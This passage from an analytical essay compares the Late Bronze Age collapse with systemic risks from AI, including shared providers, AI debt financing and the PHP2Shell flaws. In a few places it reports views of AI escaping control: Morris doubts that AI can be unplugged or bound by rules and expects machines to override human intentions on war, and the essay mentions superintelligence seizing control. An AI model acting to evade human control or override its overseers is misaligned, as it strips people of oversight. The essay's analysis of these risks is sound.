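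Morris had already defended the method on the grounds that he wanted to compare the most developed societies of East and West, and that an average for the whole West in 1900 would have lumped industrial England together with Russian serfs. That is a good reason to use the method for comparing East with West, but not for measuring recovery, since Assyria's rise past 24 points did not help Mycenae.

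The third step also conflates two ways a spared region can help. It can assist its damaged neighbours, as North America did after 1945, or it can make its own attempt, as Song China did centuries after Rome fell and western Europe did later with more success. The Bronze Age is a poor example of outside help. The collapse never reached China, whose score kept rising, but China played no known part in the Mediterranean's revival. Phoenician sailors, Cypriot metalworkers and Assyrian kings led that revival from inside the damaged region. A global crash might likewise leave some places functioning.

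The argument about losing spare attempts is harder to dismiss. When the Hittites fell, people in China and elsewhere carried on without noticing, but a failure that reached every country would leave no one unaffected. This argument does not depend on the index or on how fast anyone recovered.

Morris does not explain how AI would cause the crash. He includes machine intelligence with the qualification "if you think of this as a threat", but does not say that AI would break trade networks, or that one failing economy would bring down the next, as the systems-collapse theory holds for the Bronze Age. He gives the events of 1200 BCE a few sentences, as one example alongside Rome and the Second World War. He also says that he is poorly equipped to write about AI in detail, and that a historian should do so with someone who understands the technology.

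### Machines that replace people

When Morris discusses AI in the 80,000 Hours interview, he talks mostly about a different possibility, that machines will replace humans as the most capable beings on Earth. His evidence comes from evolution. He says that Neanderthals probably could not even conceive of the threat from *Homo sapiens*, and that people may understand machine intelligence no better.

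He also borrows a comparison with horses from Matt Lowenstein, a colleague at Stanford. Horses multiplied after people domesticated them about 5,000 years ago, but their numbers fell by more than 90 per cent in the twentieth century, once engines could do their work.

Morris believes that people can no longer simply unplug AI, and he doubts that built-in rules against harming humans would restrain something far more intelligent than people. But he does not expect machines to hunt people down, because he can think of little the two would need to fight over. They might compete for energy, though he assumes a superintelligence could find new sources. Machines might just ignore people, who would live much as most horses do, without understanding what their owners are doing.

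Development falls in a crash, but it could keep rising to 5,000 points and beyond if machines displaced people in this way, because the index measures what a society can do, regardless of who benefits. The Late Bronze Age collapse is no evidence for displacement, since it left the region less capable, whereas Morris expects machines to become more capable than anything before them.

In the interview, Morris even suggests that machine intelligence might protect against a crash. He argues that violence declines when someone is strong enough to frighten everyone else out of using it. Britain did this for the world in the nineteenth century and the United States has done it since 1945, but he thinks other powers increasingly doubt that America still can, much as Germany came to doubt Britain before 1914. He expects that at some point in the next century the intentions of machines will matter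 more than those of humans, and that machines will not allow wars that damage their interests. Until then, the world has to rely on a weakening United States to deter violence while thousands of nuclear warheads exist, and Morris ranks nuclear war as the greatest threat to humanity.

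## Could failure spread through an AI-dependent economy in the same way?

Cline attributes the collapse to a chain reaction. He later joined a team of network scientists and risk analysts that built a computer model of the Bronze Age states to see whether this was possible.

### The Bronze Age as a network

In *Are civilizations destined to collapse?*, Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues (2024) model the eastern Mediterranean as a network of ten nodes, made up of nine regions (Assyria, Babylonia, Canaan, Crete, Cyprus, Egypt, mainland Greece, the Hittite empire and western Anatolia) and the city of Ugarit. The network has 21 diplomatic links and 27 trade links. The team graded each link from one to four, mostly on the evidence in Cline's *1177 B.C.*, and kept only those graded three or four.

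A node fails if it has fewer than two diplomatic links to surviving nodes or keeps less than a third of its trade links. The computer then removes the failed node's links and applies the same test to its partners, repeating this until no more nodes fail.

Removing one node did no further damage in eight of ten cases and brought down only one more node in the other two. The paper inconsistently lists mainland Greece in both groups. Removing two nodes did no further damage for 27 of the 45 possible pairs, and for another 15 it brought down at most two of the remaining eight nodes. Of the other three pairs, removing Egypt and Ugarit left only three nodes standing, and removing the Hittites along with either Egypt or Ugarit left none.

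Linkov and colleagues think the Hittites and Ugarit could have started the real cascade. They rule out the Hittites and Egypt as the starting pair because Egypt never fully collapsed. When the simulation starts with the Hittites and Ugarit, western Anatolia, Cyprus and Canaan fall next because they have too few allies left, and then Greece and Crete fall because they have lost too much trade. Egypt falls after losing six of its eight trading partners, and Assyria and Babylonia fall last.

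Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia all fall in the model, but in reality they survived. Linkov and colleagues count it in the model's favour that these three fall last. Cyprus falls in the first round, although it came through the real collapse better than almost anywhere else. In reality, the first Greek palaces also burned before Ugarit did. One reason for these errors may be that nodes in the model can never find new partners, whereas the Phoenician ports prospered by doing so.

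The rules are also partly arbitrary. The team chose a minimum of two diplomatic links because one made the network "too robust" and three made it collapse without any shock. The trade threshold mattered less, since a half or two-thirds gave similar results. Because the team picked the diplomatic threshold to allow some cascades, the model can't show that cascades were likely.

The model also doesn't test the bronze trade. The team tried a rule that a state would fall if it lost its only source of an essential good, but had too little data on who supplied what. In the final version, all trade links count equally, whether they carried tin or pottery.

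The model does illustrate Cline's point that links between members help in a local disaster but become a weakness when several members are in trouble at once. Failures that happen together, as they might in a regional drought, are therefore more dangerous than the same number spread over time.

Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the precipice*, discuss the model's implications for today without running a new simulation. They say the Bronze Age states had little in reserve because they had outgrown what their land could support and needed more and more resources to maintain their complex societies, a problem Tainter described. They warn that losing as few as two nodes could bring down a whole system. But that number comes from a model with ten nodes and thresholds chosen by the modelers, so it is not a sound estimate for a world economy with about 200 countries and millions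 of firms.

### Ten firms and one provider

An invented example shows why it matters whether AI services fail at the same time. Ten firms each have a 2 per cent chance of losing their AI service on any given day. They can use ten providers that fail independently or all share one.

| On any given day | Ten independent providers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of firms without AI | 0.2 | 0.2 |
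| Chance that at least one firm loses it | 18% | 2% |
| Chance that at least five lose it | about 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 50 |
| Chance that all ten lose it | about 1 in 10^17 | 1 in 50 |

If all ten firms share a provider, outages occur on fewer days, but each one stops all ten firms at once. A hospital that buys from all of them would much prefer that they used ten different providers. The firms have no reason to care, because each faces a 2 per cent risk either way. If the shared provider is slightly cheaper or more reliable, they will all choose it.

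The firms in this example have common exposure to the same weakness, but this is not a cascade, because no failure passes from one firm to another. A cascade could begin if customers of a failed provider moved to its rivals. If one of ten equal-sized providers goes down, each of the other nine must take on 11 per cent more work. If they have only 10 per cent spare capacity, they all overload. With 15 per cent, they can survive any single failure, but two at once would add 25 per cent to everyone's load and bring down the rest. The Bronze Age model behaves in much the same way, but the obvious remedy here is to pay for computers that usually sit idle.

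### Chips, cloud services and debt

AI providers are rarely fully independent of one another. A few companies train the leading models, and even competitors may rent space in the same data centres. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of their advanced chips. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that shared technologies and providers are deepening connections across the financial system. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) discussed the operational risks from AI service providers.

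Losing the chip supply would disrupt the economy more slowly than losing a cloud service. If chip factories closed, AI would stop growing, but installed chips would keep working for years, just as bronze swords still cut after the tin stopped arriving. A cloud failure halts work at once, but engineers can often fix it within hours. The worst case would be sudden damage that takes years to repair, such as a war that destroyed both chip factories and data centres.

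Debt is the route that most resembles the Bronze Age model, because a lender whose borrower defaults may then default too. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice the previous year's amount and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) puts the total exposure of six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) at just over $4 trillion. This figure includes debts, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, and is not a forecast of losses.

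The Bank calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". For example, it is circular when a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer.

The Bank thinks stress in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread to others, but such stress has not yet spread far. Between July and November 2026, investors repeatedly changed their minds about what AI companies would earn. Hedge funds also helped push up French government borrowing costs by cutting back their positions. Effects on other markets were limited, and the British financial system held up. But these were mild tests, and the Bank adds that growing public debts leave governments less able to respond to the next shock.

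A financial crash would not switch AI off. A data centre can keep running after its owner goes bankrupt, and the creditors would want to sell it to someone who would use it. The people most at risk from this kind of cascade are workers, pensioners and taxpayers, including many who never use AI.

### Shared software

PHP, a programming language, runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that security researchers had found using AI models. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the fixes. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws first, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

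By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass attacks. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether PHP2Shell was a real emergency or people overreacted. That is hard to settle, because the rush to install the fixes may have prevented mass attacks.

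PHP2Shell was a case of common exposure. Otherwise unrelated sites had the same flaw on the same day because they ran the same software, and the flaw did not spread from one site to another. Sharing software also made the repair easier, since one set of fixes worked for every site. If the sites had been divided among ten programming languages, each emergency would have been smaller, but there would probably have been more of them.

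### Speed and reserves

Modern societies are in some ways much better placed to handle failures than the palaces were. Engineers can notice an outage within minutes, while the king of Ugarit had to send appeals for help by messenger. Firms can stock spare parts, keep copies of their data and sign contracts with a second supplier.

But firms can't stockpile the AI service itself the way a Hittite town could store grain to get through one bad harvest, because today's computing can't be saved for tomorrow. The closest they can come is to keep a smaller model on their own machines and retain staff who still know how to do the work. That knowledge may disappear during an AI transition, when AI takes over a large share of economic, scientific and military work. People could lose skills they left entirely to machines, much as the Greeks lost writing along with the palaces.

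Failures also spread faster now. A faulty update can reach every customer before anyone notices the fault, and few regions are far enough outside the system to help. But repairs can spread just as quickly, and most outages end within days, while the Bronze Age collapse took decades. An AI failure would cause comparable damage only if it outlasted people's reserves of food, fuel and money, or destroyed things that take years to rebuild, and none of the failures described here came close to doing either.

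### Could AI make societies more resilient?

Galaitsi and colleagues are fairly hopeful about technology. They argue that network analysis can predict how a disruption would move through supply chains, and that simulations can find tipping points in advance. New inventions can also ease the limits on land and resources. They are writing about data analysis in general, but AI should make all of this cheaper and faster. With PHP2Shell, for example, AI helped researchers find the flaws in time for developers to fix them.

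They also suggest that such analysis could have helped to prevent the Bronze Age collapse, which seems doubtful. Ammurapi's letter from Ugarit shows that he knew about the threat but lacked the soldiers to respond. A government can use AI to find out that its grain reserves are too small, but it must still buy the grain.

AI might be more valuable after a disaster than before one. A model stored on local computers could give medical and engineering advice to a town cut off from the outside world. The town would then be less likely to lose knowledge if it lost a few specialists. It would still need working machines and electricity, so a local model would help during a network failure but not a power failure.

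### Kemp's Goliaths

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, calls the Late Bronze Age "a Mediterranean microcosm of our contemporary world". But in *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), he warns against learning from a single case and compares more than 300 states from the past 5,000 years. He uses "Goliath" to mean a society in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour.

*Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, describes the pattern Kemp finds. Elites take a growing share of wealth and compete for status, and the need to keep power distorts their decisions. Eventually they mishandle a rebellion, a drought or some other shock. Kemp thinks the whole world is now a single Goliath on a "rungless ladder", where a higher climb means a worse fall.

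Kemp lists AI among the threats to this global society, though he considers it more hypothetical than nuclear war or climate change. He regards work on controllable AI as useful but short-sighted if companies and countries keep racing one another, because the next race will produce another dangerous technology. Backup suppliers might help in an outage, but they would not address this problem.

Kemp also argues that collapse has often been good for ordinary people. In the decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, deaths in childbirth dropped by 30 per cent and infant mortality by 24 per cent. The Greek example in Wismayer's profile, that the fall of the Mycenaean palaces helped lead to Athenian democracy, is weaker because democracy arrived about seven centuries later.

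Kemp nevertheless expects future collapses to be much grimmer than past ones, partly because more than half of humanity now lives in cities. A farmer near Pylos could grow food without the palace, but a city dweller whose food, water and wages all depend on computers could not fall back on farming if those computers failed.

### Slow damage

Most discussions of extinction from AI imagine a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an alternative she calls accumulative risk. In this scenario, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

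Kasirzadeh describes two ways the harms could grow. One AI system's mistake may become another's input, so that the error gets larger at each step. Harms can also reinforce themselves, as when citizens resist increased surveillance and the government responds by watching them even more closely. Economic, political and military troubles then make one another worse.

Kasirzadeh's main example is a scenario set in 2040. In it, fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone. She calls this a "perfect storm", the phrase Cline once used for the Bronze Age collapse.

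Kasirzadeh's theory has the same structure as the systems-collapse theory and shares one of its problems. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage is too much, so nobody can tell how close a society is to the threshold, and almost any bad news about AI can count as evidence. Bardi's complaint about "several stressors" applies here too. The Bronze Age collapse also doesn't support the claim that recovery would be impossible, since the Mediterranean did recover.

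### Harm from AI that works

Much of what Kasirzadeh describes would happen while AI was working as its owners intended. The same is true of the "Silicon Goliath", Kemp's name for a future in which advanced algorithms crush democracy and freedom. Backups and spare capacity protect people from losing a service, but they also make a harmful service harder to stop. For example, a police state with ten independent surveillance systems is no safer for its citizens than one with a single system.

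The Bronze Age comparison is relevant mainly to the loss of services. People suffered when the palaces stopped collecting grain, paying soldiers and distributing metal. They may also have suffered while the palaces were running well, but that is a question about who held power, which a model of broken links can't be used to answer.

If ten banks use the same model to judge loans, and the model underestimates a certain risk, all ten will make the same kind of bad loans while every system appears to be working. The banks share a common exposure, but no outage alerts anyone to it. AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, could make such errors harder to contain. The Bank of England says recent incidents have shown how hard agents are to control, both individually and in groups. A bank could protect itself by using a second model to check the first, provided the two don't make the same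 errors.
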